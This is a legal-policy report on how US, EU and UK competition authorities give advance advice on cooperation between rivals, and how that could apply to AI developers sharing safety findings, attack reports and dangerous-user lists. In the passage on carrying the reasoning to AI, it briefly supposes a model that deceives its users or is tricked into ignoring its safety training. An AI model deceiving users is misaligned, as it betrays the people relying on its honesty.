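Until 2026, a company might also have preferred the FTC for its independence. The 1914 law that created the agency allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". President Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these. She was told only that her staying on would be inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

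On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court held that the restriction on removing commissioners was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes the FTC as now just as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has nevertheless defended the agency's continuing role in antitrust.

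A president who dislikes an AI safety agreement can now replace FTC commissioners at once with people who will withdraw the agency's opinion on it. Presidents could already choose the chair and fill seats as commissioners' terms ran out, and a new majority could rescind old advice. But gaining a majority that way could take years, and the commissioners who had approved a plan might still be there to defend it.

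The ruling does not remove the protection for past reliance, which comes from the FTC's own rules and not from the commissioners' job security. If a new administration rescinds a Commission opinion, a company can therefore still be protected for what it did under the previous one, as long as it stops promptly. Developers could end an exchange of incident reports within a day. A jointly owned laboratory with its own staff and long contracts would be much harder to close, so they should agree on how to close it before asking the FTC to approve it.

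## What have past letters said about sharing threat and safety information?

Both US agencies have answered companies outside AI that wanted to warn one another about attackers, insecure equipment or untrustworthy business partners. The agencies said they did not intend to challenge any of the four schemes described here. Two dealt with threats to computer systems, and two were shared lists of business partners that a company had dropped.

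### Weaknesses in energy companies' equipment

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organisation, wanted energy companies to share information about the security of their systems. The companies had come to depend on networked computers, and a presidential commission had concluded in 1997 that sharing information was the quickest way to protect critical infrastructure from attack. The Department of Justice (2000) replied to EPRI on 2 October 2000.

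EPRI proposed two kinds of information exchange. Companies would share good practices, such as how to look for vulnerabilities and how to restore service after an attack. They would also report, product by product, the weaknesses they found in the equipment and software they used, along with test results and possible fixes. Manufacturers could take part to address problems in their own products. EPRI thought it might later add real-time reports of attacks.

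The Department did not explain how such a plan could harm competition, but EPRI's safeguards suggest two dangers. Energy companies might discuss their own prices, or they might act together against a supplier whose product had a flaw. EPRI promised that participants would exchange no prices, capacity figures or future plans, and that nobody would use the programme to negotiate with vendors. Neither EPRI nor any participant would recommend for or against a product, and each company would make its own purchasing decisions. Any company directly involved in producing or distributing energy could join.

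The Department's reasoning is one paragraph long. It thought that bans on discussing "price, purchasing and future product innovation" should be enough to prevent harm, as long as the companies limited the exchange to physical and cyber security. It added that the exchange could help competition if it made security cheaper and consumers benefited.

### Reports of attacks

Fourteen years later, lawyers were still warning some companies that sharing information about cyber threats with competitors could raise antitrust concerns. The two agencies responded on 10 April 2014 with their joint *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. They wrote that they did not consider antitrust law "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing" and that they would normally apply the rule of reason.

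Under that test the agencies would look first at why the companies were sharing. They assumed that companies "virtually always" share threat information to protect their networks. They would then look at what the companies shared, typically threat signatures, which are strings of data that identify malicious software, or the internet addresses from which attacks come. A competitor could not learn about prices or business plans from either. Finally, the agencies would ask whether the exchange made it easier or more tempting for companies to raise prices or to reduce output, quality, service or innovation. They thought this unlikely "in the abstract" but said the answer would depend heavily on the facts.

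The statement reassures companies but doesn't give them a safe harbour, since the agencies never promised not to sue. They warned in a footnote that antitrust problems could arise if companies used an exchange as a cover for fixing prices or dividing up markets. The Antitrust Division gave a similar warning in 1998, when manufacturers wanted to share ways of fixing the Year 2000 computer problem. It said it would be concerned if they used the repairs as a pretext for exchanging prices or agreeing not to deal with certain suppliers.

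When the agencies issued the statement, the Division had reviewed only one plan for sharing cybersecurity information, EPRI's. Baer, then the head of the Division, told reporters that the analysis in the EPRI letter was still the agencies' enforcement policy. CyberPoint International, a security company, soon proposed a second plan, a platform called TruSTAR, short for "True Security Through Anonymous Reporting". Members would report attacks, with details of the attackers, their targets and possible remedies. According to the Department of Justice, members could report with complete anonymity. They could also discuss the threats anonymously in a forum.

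Competitors could use an anonymous forum to drop hints about prices. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues First Business Review Letter Following Agencies’ Joint Policy Statements* (2014) reports that CyberPoint addressed this by requiring each member to certify, before taking part, that it would not exchange prices, costs or output levels, or otherwise try to coordinate with competitors. Members also had to be in good standing with government agencies and meet minimum technical criteria.

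On 2 October 2014 the Division said it did not intend to challenge TruSTAR. The Department of Justice's *Digest of Business Reviews* gives three reasons: the platform's purpose did not suggest harm, the data was too technical to help companies coordinate, and the safeguards were adequate. The Division also expected consumers to benefit from cheaper network security. The main safeguard was the members' promise, which suggests the Division saw little risk in the information itself.

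The 2014 statement is probably still in force. When the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, the Department of Justice said this did not "withdraw, modify, or otherwise impact" the cybersecurity statement, though that confirms its status only as of that date. The statement has lost some of its support, because its analysis quotes the withdrawn guidelines at length and cites policy statements on health care that the agencies had already withdrawn in 2023. The EPRI letter still supports it, as does *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision that recognised that exchanges of information between competitors can make a market more competitive.

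The agencies may yet replace it with guidance that is more useful to AI companies. In February 2026 the Department of Justice and the FTC asked the public whether new guidance on cooperation should cover information and data sharing. In May the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to create clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

### Shared lists of terminated agents

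Frontier developers may want to warn one another about dangerous users as well as attacks. The nearest precedent comes from money transmitters such as Western Union and MoneyGram, which send money through agents, typically local shops. Laws against money laundering and terrorist financing require transmitters to check their agents. But an agent that one transmitter had dropped could apply to another that didn't know its record.

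In 2013 the Money Services Round Table, a trade association of six national money transmitters, asked the FTC about a proposed shared database of terminated agents. The database would list agents who had broken the law or a transmitter's contract terms or policies, according to Orrick's *FTC Advisory Opinion Supports Money Transmitters’ Proposed Information Exchange* (2013).

The database created a risk of a boycott because, as Schneider notes in *Lessons for Associations from 2013 Antitrust Activity*, it could allow transmitters to shut out any agent that one of them had dropped. If they all did so, one company's decision could exclude an agent from the whole industry. To guard against this, the association proposed that an outside vendor would maintain the database and keep it secure, and that any licensed transmitter that was not a bank could join. Participation would be voluntary, and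 each transmitter would decide for itself whether to appoint an agent on the list.

FTC staff wrote on 4 September 2013 that they had no present intention of recommending a case. The FTC said the exchange did not appear to have an anticompetitive goal, was not designed to help transmitters coordinate, and would help them obey the law and protect consumers from fraudulent agents.

The Department of Justice (2008) had already accepted a similar database from External Compliance Officer, a consulting firm. The United States then had about 600 licensed transmitters and tens of thousands of agents. The firm planned to record only the agent's identity, which transmitter had dropped it and when, its current status, and a general reason ("compliance", "non-payment", "contractual" or "other"). It would also write to each agent it listed and send the agent a copy of the entry on request, which the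 Department thought would help keep the list accurate.

Both databases could include agents terminated for breach of contract, so the agencies did not require every entry to involve a suspected crime. The range of reasons for listing an agent mattered less because no transmitter had to act on an entry.

### The recurring safeguards

The four plans had similar safeguards, although not every plan had all of them. The companies shared technical data or basic facts about an agent, and nothing about their prices or business plans. Participation was generally voluntary and open to the whole industry, or at least to anyone who met stated criteria. A separate organisation ran each exchange, so rivals did not have to pass information directly to one another.

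Involving an outside firm can make cooperation acceptable even between close competitors. In 2014, two companies that leased trailers for shipping containers at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach wanted to let customers return equipment at either company's sites. They competed directly and would continue to do so. The Department of Justice said an outside firm would ensure that the data they exchanged did not concern customer pricing, and its Antitrust Division did not object.

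Independent decisions are probably the most important of these safeguards, because they stop an exchange of information from becoming an agreement about what to do with it. Each of EPRI's participants would reduce its security risk to a level it found acceptable. AI developers could likewise share a warning about a dangerous capability and leave each company to decide whether to delay a release. If they also agreed with each other to delay, these letters would not help them.

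The agencies largely relied on the applicants' descriptions of how the safeguards would work, and they answered before the exchanges began. The letters therefore show what the agencies will accept in a proposal, but they are not evidence that the safeguards worked.

### How far the reasoning carries to AI

The reasoning applies most easily to attacks on AI systems. If OpenAI told Anthropic which network addresses and query patterns an attacker was using, that would be much like sharing a threat signature. In a footnote, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission quoted a definition of a cybersecurity threat that includes unauthorised access to an information system, manipulation of it and theft of its information. Stealing a model's files would clearly qualify, and tricking a model into ignoring its safety training might count as manipulation. Distillation is harder to classify,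 because the person doing it may be a paying customer who has only broken the terms of service. Developers also have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, which weakens the agencies' assumption that companies share information to protect their networks.

Many safety findings concern dangers from the product itself rather than from an attacker, such as a test showing that a model deceives its users or could help somebody make a weapon. The 2014 statement does not cover such findings, so developers would have to argue by analogy. EPRI's plan did include test results and fixes, but the energy companies were discussing equipment they had bought, while AI developers would be discussing products they sell in competition with one another.

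A 2012 letter about nuclear power comes closer to safety in this sense. In it, the Division accepted a plan by seven electricity companies, the STARS Alliance, to share staff, equipment and good practice at their nuclear plants, partly because this might improve safety. But the Division also relied on the companies mostly selling electricity in different regions, whereas frontier developers compete for many of the same customers.

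The harder problem is that a safety finding can reveal a developer's plans. Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Its rivals would want to know so that they could test their own models for the same ability. But they would also learn how capable the developer's next model is. If the developer adds that it needs three months to build safeguards, they could estimate the release date as well. A rival rushing to catch up could then slow down or keep its prices high for longer, which would harm competition even though nobody had agreed to anything. EPRI avoided this problem by banning discussion of future product innovation, but a ban that broad would rule out some of the most useful warnings about AI.

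Timing also makes AI safety findings harder to share than cyber threat reports. The agencies had no objection to real-time reports of cyber attacks, because a fresh report is no more commercially sensitive than an old one. But a fresh finding about an AI model is much more sensitive than an old one, since the model may not be on sale yet. Developers could wait until the model's release to share the finding, but by then a rival might have released a model with the same flaw.

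A neutral body could reduce the risk by receiving the full finding and passing on only the type of danger, the test that revealed it and any remedy. The Division accepted a comparable arrangement in 2010, when three groups representing buyers of health care in California wanted to compare hospitals' costs and efficiency. They would publish index scores based on old data, without disclosing what any hospital charged. Such filtering would protect AI developers less well, because there are so few of them that rivals could often guess whose model had failed a test. Anonymous reporting like TruSTAR's would have the same weakness. Removing more detail would make guessing harder, but it could leave rivals unable to reproduce the finding.

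A shared list of dangerous users fits the precedents better, provided that each developer decides for itself whom to serve. But much of the case for both databases rested on transmitters' legal duty to check their agents, so developers without such a duty would need to justify the list in some other way. Notifying people on the list would protect those included by mistake, but it would also alert anyone trying to build a weapon. An independent reviewer could check the entries instead. Developers would be wise to leave out users they had banned only for distillation, since some of these may be competitors. Privacy law remains a separate obstacle, because the FTC staff's letter considered only competition.

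The Division may not give an answer even when a proposal has good safeguards. In 2013 Intellectual Property Exchange International asked it about a new kind of market for patent licences. The Division found the safeguards against sharing sensitive information adequate but declined to take a view because too much was uncertain about how the market would work. Officials may find AI safety plans similarly unfamiliar. In September 2026 a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Developers could make the decision easier by submitting sample warnings, so that officials can see exactly what a competitor would learn from them.

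## How do European Commission guidance letters work?

The European Commission has offered guidance letters on new or unresolved questions of competition law since 2004, but it issued none under this procedure until July 2025, when it sent two. One went to port operators that wanted to buy equipment together and the other to car makers that wanted to negotiate patent licences together.

### Why the Commission stopped approving agreements

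Under the old notification system, set up by Regulation 17 of 1962, only the Commission could exempt an agreement from the ban on restrictive agreements. Formal exemptions took a long time, and the Commission often closed a file with a comfort letter instead.

That system ended on 1 May 2004, when Regulation 1/2003 came into force, according to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. An agreement that meets the conditions for an exemption in Article 101(3) is now valid without a prior decision. The Commission wanted to concentrate on the most serious infringements. It also reasoned that companies know the facts of their own agreements and can look up the law in judgments, past decisions and its guidelines. According to the *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022), such self-assessment is reliable "in the vast majority of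 cases". A scheme in which rivals test one another's unreleased AI models may well be an exception, because it has no close precedent.

In 2004 the Commission adopted a notice that let companies consult it if guidelines and case law left them genuinely uncertain, as Cuatrecasas' *New commission notice on informal guidance concerning articles 101 and 102 TFEU* explains. By 2022 it had issued no guidance under that notice, as it acknowledged in an announcement available in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Competition: Commission seeks feedback on revised antitrust informal guidance notice*. The conditions were strict and the Commission interpreted them strictly, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance on questions of competition law* (2022). For example, the Commission would answer only if it needed no facts beyond those the company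 had supplied. The blog suggests that the Commission saw the need for more guidance during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it sent companies a couple of comfort letters. The Commission adopted a new notice on 3 October 2022.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the new notice had changed. Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* describes letters as "somewhat easier" to obtain under it, while Ünekbas (2022), in *The Revised Informal Guidance Regime Brings Little to the Table*, doubted that the revision had added anything. The Commission then issued no letters for almost three years. That seems to support Ünekbas, but the Commission may have had few requests to answer, since De Brauw's *Antitrust and ESG* (2025) suggests that companies submitted no plans for sustainability cooperation in that time.

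### What the Commission will consider

A request has to pass two tests under the 2022 notice. It must raise a new or unresolved question, meaning one that EU legislation, court judgments, the Commission's published guidance and its earlier letters do not answer clearly enough. A public answer must also be useful to more people than the applicant. The Commission judges this by one or more of the following:

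- the economic importance of the goods or services, especially to consumers
- whether the agreement's aims fit the Commission's priorities or the EU's interest
- the size of the investments linked to the agreement
- how widely companies in the EU use similar agreements, or are likely to.

A company that passes both tests still has no right to a letter, because the Commission issues one only when doing so is compatible with its enforcement priorities.

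The Commission does not answer questions that are hypothetical or about agreements that have already ended. If the companies have not yet acted, their planning must have reached "a sufficiently advanced stage". The Commission will also normally refuse guidance if a case before the EU's Court of Justice raises a similar issue, or if the Commission itself, a national competition authority or a national court in the EU has proceedings open on the agreement.

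Unlike the US Antitrust Division, the Commission accepts questions about agreements already in force. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore ask it about their existing exchange of information on distillation. But asking would draw the Commission's attention to conduct it could fine them for if it disagreed with their view of the law.

Applicants do much of the legal work themselves. They identify every company involved, ask specific questions and supply "full and exhaustive information" with the relevant documents. They also explain why they think the question is new, why a public answer would be useful, and how they think the law applies to their agreement. They must declare that, as far as they know, no national court or authority in the EU has an open case on the agreement. Applicants may be more comfortable writing a new assessment for the Commission than giving the Antitrust Division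 existing documents about a plan's legality.

Before applying, a company can discuss its request informally and in confidence with the Commission's competition department. Once it has applied, the Commission may ask it for more information and, in exceptional cases, ask other companies. The Commission may also share the papers with national competition authorities and ask for their views. The notice sets no deadline, and the Commission promises only its "best efforts" to tell applicants within a reasonable time what it intends to do.

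A company can withdraw its request at any point, but the Commission keeps the information and can use it to start an investigation. It publishes the letters it issues, after agreeing with the applicants on a version that leaves out their business secrets. The notice does not provide for publishing requests that fail, so a company that gets no letter may be able to keep its attempt private, which it could not do if the Antitrust Division declined to take a view on its plan.

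### What the Commission promises about fines

Companies that break EU competition law risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. When companies obtain a guidance letter, the Commission undertakes that "in principle" it will not fine them for anything they do in good-faith reliance on it. They lose this protection if the information they gave the Commission was materially inaccurate or if the facts have since changed materially.

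The Commission can still investigate the agreement later. It will take its letter into account, but it can reach a different view because of new facts, a complaint, a court judgment, market developments or a wider change in its policy. It can also modify or revoke the letter if the public interest requires it.

Unlike the FTC's commissioners, the Commission does not have to warn a company that it has changed its mind. In a footnote to the notice, it reserves the right to investigate an agreement and fine the applicants without first revoking its letter. This seems to conflict with its promise about good faith. The footnote probably concerns companies the promise no longer covers, for example because their business has changed, but a cautious company would check regularly that its letter still matches its conduct.

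The promise covers only the Commission's fines. National authorities and courts can apply the same EU rules, and they may take account of a guidance letter "as they see fit". A letter can also depend on stated facts or have an expiry date. An expiry date could be useful in AI, since the Commission might be more willing to accept joint testing for two years than indefinitely.

### The port operators' letter

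The Commission issued its first two letters on 9 July 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *First Informal Guidance Letters on Sustainability-Related Agreements* (2025). One was a reply to APM Terminals, part of the shipping group Maersk. APM and other port operators wanted to replace the diesel vehicles that move containers around European ports with battery-electric ones. De Brauw explains that the electric vehicles cost more and that different suppliers' charging equipment was incompatible. The operators planned to buy vehicles jointly and agree on minimum technical specifications. This would help suppliers predict demand, and the operators expected to pay less.

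Joint buying can harm competition if the buyers become powerful enough to squeeze their suppliers, or if they learn so much about one another's costs that they compete less for customers. The Commission said the plan raised no concerns as long as the operators capped the volume of demand they pooled, remained free to buy independently, and exchanged only the sensitive information that was strictly necessary.

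A&L Goodbody's *A turning point for sustainability cooperation under competition law* dates the operators' proposal to December 2024. If they approached the Commission immediately, they waited about seven months for an answer, slightly longer than companies usually wait for a business review letter in the United States.

### The car makers' letter

The other letter concerned the Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group, which BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and the industrial company Thyssenkrupp planned to form. They wanted to negotiate jointly for licences to standard-essential patents, which manufacturers must use to make products that work with a standard such as 5G or wifi. The Commission considered the group similar to joint purchasing but treated it as a new form of cooperation, because its members would be licensing intellectual property instead of buying goods.

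The Commission's general guidelines treat joint buyers as unlikely to have market power if they hold no more than 15% of both the market they buy in and the market they sell in. The Commission thought the car makers were unlikely to account for more than 15% of total demand for the patents, because many other industries use the same technologies. Their share of vehicle sales was above 15%, according to Arnold & Porter, but they still received a favourable letter.

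The safeguards resembled those at the ports. Other car makers and parts suppliers could join the group, patent owners could choose not to negotiate with it, and members would share only the information they needed for the negotiations. The Commission therefore considered harm to competition unlikely.

ip fray's *EU Commission issues comfort letter to Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group* (2025) reports that patent owners doubted the group was necessary, since most of the car industry already had licences through a patent pool called Avanci. The headline also describes the letter as "policy-driven" enforcement, or non-enforcement. That description has some basis, since the Commission said the project would help the EU reach its green and digital goals, according to MLex's *Car industry sees full EU antitrust guidance on patent-licensing group* (2025). The port operators' plan also served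 a climate goal. But the Commission explicitly considers its priorities when deciding whether to answer, and both letters rest on ordinary reasoning about buying power and exchanges of information.

The Commission was much harsher on another agreement among car makers that year. On 1 April 2025 it fined 15 manufacturers and their trade association about €458 million for a cartel in the recycling of old vehicles, according to the Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026). De Brauw contrasts this with genuine joint buying, in which members negotiate with the supplier together, whereas members of a buyers' cartel negotiate individually and coordinate in secret. The manufacturers had also agreed not to promote information about recycling, which may have reduced the pressure on each of them to do more than the law required. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they agreed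 not to advertise their safety results, even if they only wanted to prevent misleading claims.

The Commission published the text of both letters on 3 September 2025, so other companies can use the reasoning in their self-assessments. In December 2025, De Brauw said it was too early to tell whether the letters were the start of a regular practice or a "false start".

### Other ways to get an answer in Europe

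Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission formally decide that an agreement does not infringe EU competition law. Such a decision is stronger than a guidance letter because national authorities and courts may not contradict it, so developers would gain protection across the EU. But they cannot apply for one. The Commission acts on its own initiative, in exceptional cases where the public interest calls for it, and by 2022 it had apparently never done so, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog.

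Companies can also approach a national authority, as the four companies in the car group did before they got their letter from the Commission. In June 2024 Germany's Federal Cartel Office said it would tolerate the group, according to Noerr's *Update on Licensing Negotiation Groups* (2025). That answer left the Commission and the authorities in other member states free to object, which is presumably why the companies also wanted a letter from the Commission.

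De Brauw reports that the Dutch authority has gone further than most by committing not to act against certain sustainability agreements that comply with its own policy, even though they may be incompatible with EU rules as the Commission interprets them. Frontier developers sell the same models throughout the EU, so guidance from one national authority would be useful to them mainly as a first step.

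Farmers have a better procedure than any of these, because they can ask the Commission for an opinion on an agreement to improve sustainability, and it must answer within four months. EU farm law also allows such agreements to raise prices or reduce output if this is indispensable to meeting a standard stricter than the law requires. The Commission gave its first opinion of this kind to wine producers in the south of France. It approved their plan to set indicative prices with their buyers for organic and other environmentally certified wine. The prices would cover production costs plus a margin of up to 20%.

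AI developers have no equivalent law. If they agreed to delay model releases to meet a stricter safety standard, their agreement would have to satisfy the general conditions of Article 101(3), and the Commission would have no deadline for answering them. The EU would need legislation to create a similar exception for AI safety.

The EU is revising Regulation 1/2003, though apparently to address other problems. The Commission began a consultation on 10 July 2025, the day after it issued the two letters. It wants faster investigations, better tools for collecting digital evidence and closer coordination with national authorities. The Commission's report on a workshop that December lists inspections, complaints, access to files, interim measures and remedies as topics of discussion, but not advance guidance. The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026 and expected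 member states to agree on the text no earlier than 2027, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). Developers who want an answer soon will therefore have to use the 2022 notice.

### How a request from AI developers might fare

AI developers could probably show that a public answer would be useful. Their products are economically important, and the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An agreement with the same purpose would fit the EU's priorities at least as well as one on electric vehicles for ports.

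Whether the question was new would depend on the kind of cooperation. The Commission has published guidelines on exchanges of information between competitors, so it might refuse a letter to developers who wanted to share reports of attacks, on the ground that the guidelines already cover their question. That explanation would be fairly reassuring. Testing a rival's unreleased model is more likely to count as new. Developers can tell from the existing guidance that a rival's release plans are sensitive, but the guidance may not make clear how much a tester can learn about the model without learning too much about those plans.

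Article 101 expressly covers agreements that limit production or technical development, so the basic rule on an agreed slowdown is already clear. It is less clear whether preventing a catastrophe could count among the benefits that justify an exemption, and developers could ask about that alone. The Commission may answer only part of a request. If developers submitted a broad safety agreement, the Commission could address the sharing of test results and leave out the slowdown.

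The reasoning in the 2025 letters would be of limited help to AI developers, because both letters concerned things that companies buy. The car makers would still compete to sell cars, and the Commission could rely on their small share of demand for the patents. A safety agreement usually concerns the models that the developers sell, and the participants would struggle to show a small combined market share because so few companies train frontier models.

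The letters would be more useful to developers who wanted to hire outside safety auditors together. Auditors with the right expertise may be scarce, and a joint contract could give them enough predictable work to justify training more staff. The developers could adopt the port operators' safeguards almost unchanged by limiting how much auditing they bought jointly, remaining free to hire their own auditors and keeping each company's results from the others. Problems would arise if they also agreed not to release any model until the auditors had approved it, because the agreement would restrict what they sold.

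*Buist*, the consumer lawsuit over the alleged slowdown, would not automatically block a request for a guidance letter, because it is before a US court and the exclusion for pending cases covers only proceedings in the EU. A similar lawsuit in a Dutch or German court would normally rule out a letter on the same agreement.

Confidentiality might be a greater worry. The Commission could share the developers' documents with authorities in all 27 member states. Those authorities must keep them secret, but a company might still hesitate to submit a description of how its model could help somebody build a weapon. The developers could use the confidential talks before an application to settle how much technical detail the Commission needs.

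A favourable letter would not protect AI developers from antitrust law outside the EU. De Brauw warns that a sustainability agreement that is lawful in Europe might quickly look like a "climate cartel" elsewhere. In the United States, the FTC investigated four truck manufacturers that had agreed with California's air regulator to follow its limits on truck sales and emissions. It closed the case in August 2025 after the manufacturers gave up the partnership and committed to competing independently. American AI developers with a European letter would therefore still need advice on US law, and plaintiffs in the United States could use the published letter to see what the companies had agreed to do.

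## What advice will the UK competition authority give?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a standing offer to advise companies that want to cooperate on environmental goals. It does not appear to have made a similar offer for AI safety, and it closed its more general advice procedure, the short-form opinion, in June 2021. A guidance letter from the European Commission would not be a substitute, because the UK has left the EU.

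### Short-form opinions

The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the CMA's predecessor, began issuing short-form opinions on a trial basis in 2010. The OFT said businesses had told it that fear of breaking competition law was stopping some useful collaborations. When the CMA took over in April 2014, it continued the trial and opened it to agreements between companies at different levels of a supply chain, such as a manufacturer and its distributors.

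The CMA (2014) set conditions for accepting a request that were much like the European Commission's. The agreement also needed a material link to the UK, and the companies had to wait for the opinion before entering into it. The CMA would not treat a question as new if another national authority was already considering a request about the same agreement, so companies could not have asked, for example, the UK and German authorities at the same time. The CMA could still decline a request that met every condition, because it took only a limited number of cases a year and chose them according to its own priorities.

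The companies had to write and sign a joint statement of facts. The CMA did not check it, and the OFT had called such statements "assumed facts", so an opinion was only as reliable as the companies' description. Writing the statement could be delicate for close competitors, since two AI developers, for example, would have had to explain the commercial reasons for their plan in a shared document without telling each other too much about their next models.

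The CMA aimed to publish an opinion two to three months after a formal request. But it invited that request only once it had enough information, and the discussions beforehand had no time limit. The opinion contained no definitive legal conclusion and did not bind the CMA, which promised only to "have regard" to it later. The CMA made no promise about fines, and it reserved the right to open an investigation if an enquiry gave it reasonable grounds for suspicion. But if it saw a problem with a plan, it would tell the companies and try to find minor changes that would fix the problem.

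### Wholesalers and rural landowners

In its first opinion, in April 2010, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) considered a plan by two grocery wholesalers, Makro Self-Service and Palmer & Harvey, to buy jointly to get better prices from their common suppliers. The OFT thought this was unlikely to restrict competition, because the two companies would not have the power to raise prices for their customers and might compete harder on price once their own costs fell. But it was concerned about the information they would exchange. On its advice, they agreed to share only general, aggregated data from which neither could work out the other's sensitive figures.

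The OFT issued its second opinion on 23 August 2012 to the National Farmers' Union and the Country Land and Business Association, 34 days after their formal request. They wanted to recommend a standard rate for their members to charge when broadband companies laid cables across their land. Reed Smith's *Short-form opinion on rural broadband wayleave rates* (2012) reports that the OFT considered a fixed rate anticompetitive in principle but thought the benefits of faster rural broadband outweighed the harm, so the plan could qualify for an exemption. The OFT did not grant an exemption itself, and the two associations still had to judge the plan for themselves, so The Register's headline, *OFT makes special exemption for bumpkins' wayleave charges* (2012), overstated the opinion.

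The broadband opinion is the more encouraging of the two for AI developers. The OFT said that even a plan to coordinate prices might be lawful because of its benefits. But those benefits would go largely to broadband users, whereas the main benefit of an AI safety agreement, a lower risk of disaster, would go mostly to people who were not the developers' customers.

### Why the CMA closed the procedure

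Few companies obtained opinions. In *Two Years of OFT Short-Form Opinions*, written when the OFT had issued only one, Harrison (2012) blamed the conditions for applying. Companies had to settle their plans long before they needed to act and let the OFT publish a detailed summary that suppliers and competitors could read. They also risked being warned against an arrangement they might have defended successfully later. There was some demand. In May 2011, the OFT's chief executive said that companies had made "some approaches" and that the team was waiting for a suitable second application.

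Harrison also thought it odd that the OFT excluded agreements between suppliers and distributors, which are much more common than agreements between competitors. The CMA allowed applications about such agreements from 2014 and still received none that met its criteria, which suggests that the exclusion was not the main obstacle.

On 15 June 2021 the CMA withdrew its guidance and ended the trial, saying it wanted to use its resources for its priorities after Brexit and the pandemic. It said it might still give "non-binding views on the application of competition law to novel questions". An AI developer could therefore write to the CMA today and might get an answer, but the CMA set no criteria or timetable for giving such views and made no promise about fines.

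### Advice on green agreements

Companies with environmental plans have a much clearer route to advice. The CMA's *Guidance on environmental sustainability agreements* (the Green Agreements Guidance), published on 12 October 2023, explains how the Chapter I prohibition applies to environmental agreements between businesses at the same level of a supply chain. Companies that are still unsure after reading it can ask the CMA for informal advice under its open-door policy. The CMA still offered this service as of 23 January 2026, according to its web page *Working with other businesses on environmental sustainability initiatives*.

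A company first assesses its plan against the guidance, then emails the CMA, preferably while the plan is at an early stage. It can ask for an initial discussion before it submits anything, and the CMA may comment on a draft. Trade associations and charities can apply on behalf of the companies involved. In an optional guide for applicants, the CMA asks about:

- the environmental problem, and why the companies cannot solve it by acting separately
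- any price fixing, sharing out of customers, or limits on output, quality or innovation
- the benefits of the agreement, who would receive them and whether anyone can measure them
- the competition that would remain from companies outside the agreement
- any other authority the companies have approached, and any investigation or court case about a related agreement.

The CMA asks for fairly little paperwork. It wants rough market shares if the companies already have them, but not the business plans that the US Justice Department requests for joint ventures.

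The CMA can refuse a request and sets no deadline for answering. It describes its review as "light touch", since it relies on public information and what the companies choose to share. It publishes its advice after giving the companies a chance to say what is confidential.

Unlike a short-form opinion, this advice gives companies some protection. If the CMA raises no concerns, or the companies address those it raises, it does not expect to take enforcement action, and it will not fine them if it later decides that the agreement was unlawful. Companies lose this protection if they withheld information that would have made a material difference to the CMA's view. Others can still sue for damages or an injunction in the High Court.

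### The Fairtrade request

The Fairtrade Foundation, a charity that licenses the Fairtrade mark in the UK, was the first to use the open-door policy. It wanted British grocery retailers to commit to buying extra Fairtrade bananas, coffee or cocoa from a selected group of producers for three to five years. With more secure sales, the producers could invest in farming that caused less deforestation and fewer emissions. The Fairtrade Foundation's *UK grocery retailers collaborate on sustainability in supply chains* describes the first stage as a one-year pilot.

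Several features of the plan might worry a competition authority. Competing retailers would all promise to buy a minimum amount, and would all pay at least the Fairtrade minimum price plus a premium. They would also announce their commitments publicly, so each would know something about the others' future purchases. The charity submitted its own assessment arguing that none of this would restrict competition.

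The CMA (2023) agreed on 21 November 2023, less than six weeks after publishing the guidance. Each retailer would still set its own shop prices and decide which Fairtrade products to sell. The retailers would not tell one another how much they intended to buy above the minimum, and outside firms would handle any data the charity needed. The commitments on volume and duration restricted the retailers' freedom, but the CMA thought them necessary for the scheme to work and proportionate to its aim.

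The scheme's small size was also important. It would cover less than 5% of the UK's annual coffee imports, less than 10% of its cocoa imports and less than 15% of its banana imports. The CMA warned that if the scheme grew to cover a material part of the market, the retailers would need a new assessment and could no longer rely on its statement that it did not expect to take action.

The CMA extended its promise about fines to "the parties that had implemented the agreement", although only the charity had asked for advice. A US business review letter gives narrower cover. If the CMA offered the same terms for AI, the Frontier Model Forum could ask for advice on behalf of its members, and a developer that joined the scheme later might be covered too.

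The CMA also limited its advice to the new scheme and considered the existing Fairtrade system of minimum prices only as background. Applicants therefore cannot assume that the CMA has approved an older arrangement just because it appears in the description of a new one.

The CMA's second published answer went to the environmental charity WWF-UK in March 2024. Supermarkets planned to commit jointly to getting more of their suppliers to set net zero targets by an agreed date. According to HSF Kramer's *CMA publishes informal guidance on WWF-UK climate change agreement* (2024), the CMA did not expect to take action, but it told the supermarkets to consider suppliers' feedback and to come back if they received credible evidence of significant concerns. AI developers could be in a similar position if they jointly pressed their data-centre operators to meet a security standard, since smaller operators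 might struggle to afford it.

### What an offer on AI safety would need

The existing policy does not cover AI safety agreements. The Fairtrade scheme could also have brought social benefits to farmers, but the CMA said that benefits unrelated to the environment fell outside the policy. A joint plan by AI developers to test models for dangerous capabilities would therefore not qualify, though a plan to reduce their data centres' emissions might.

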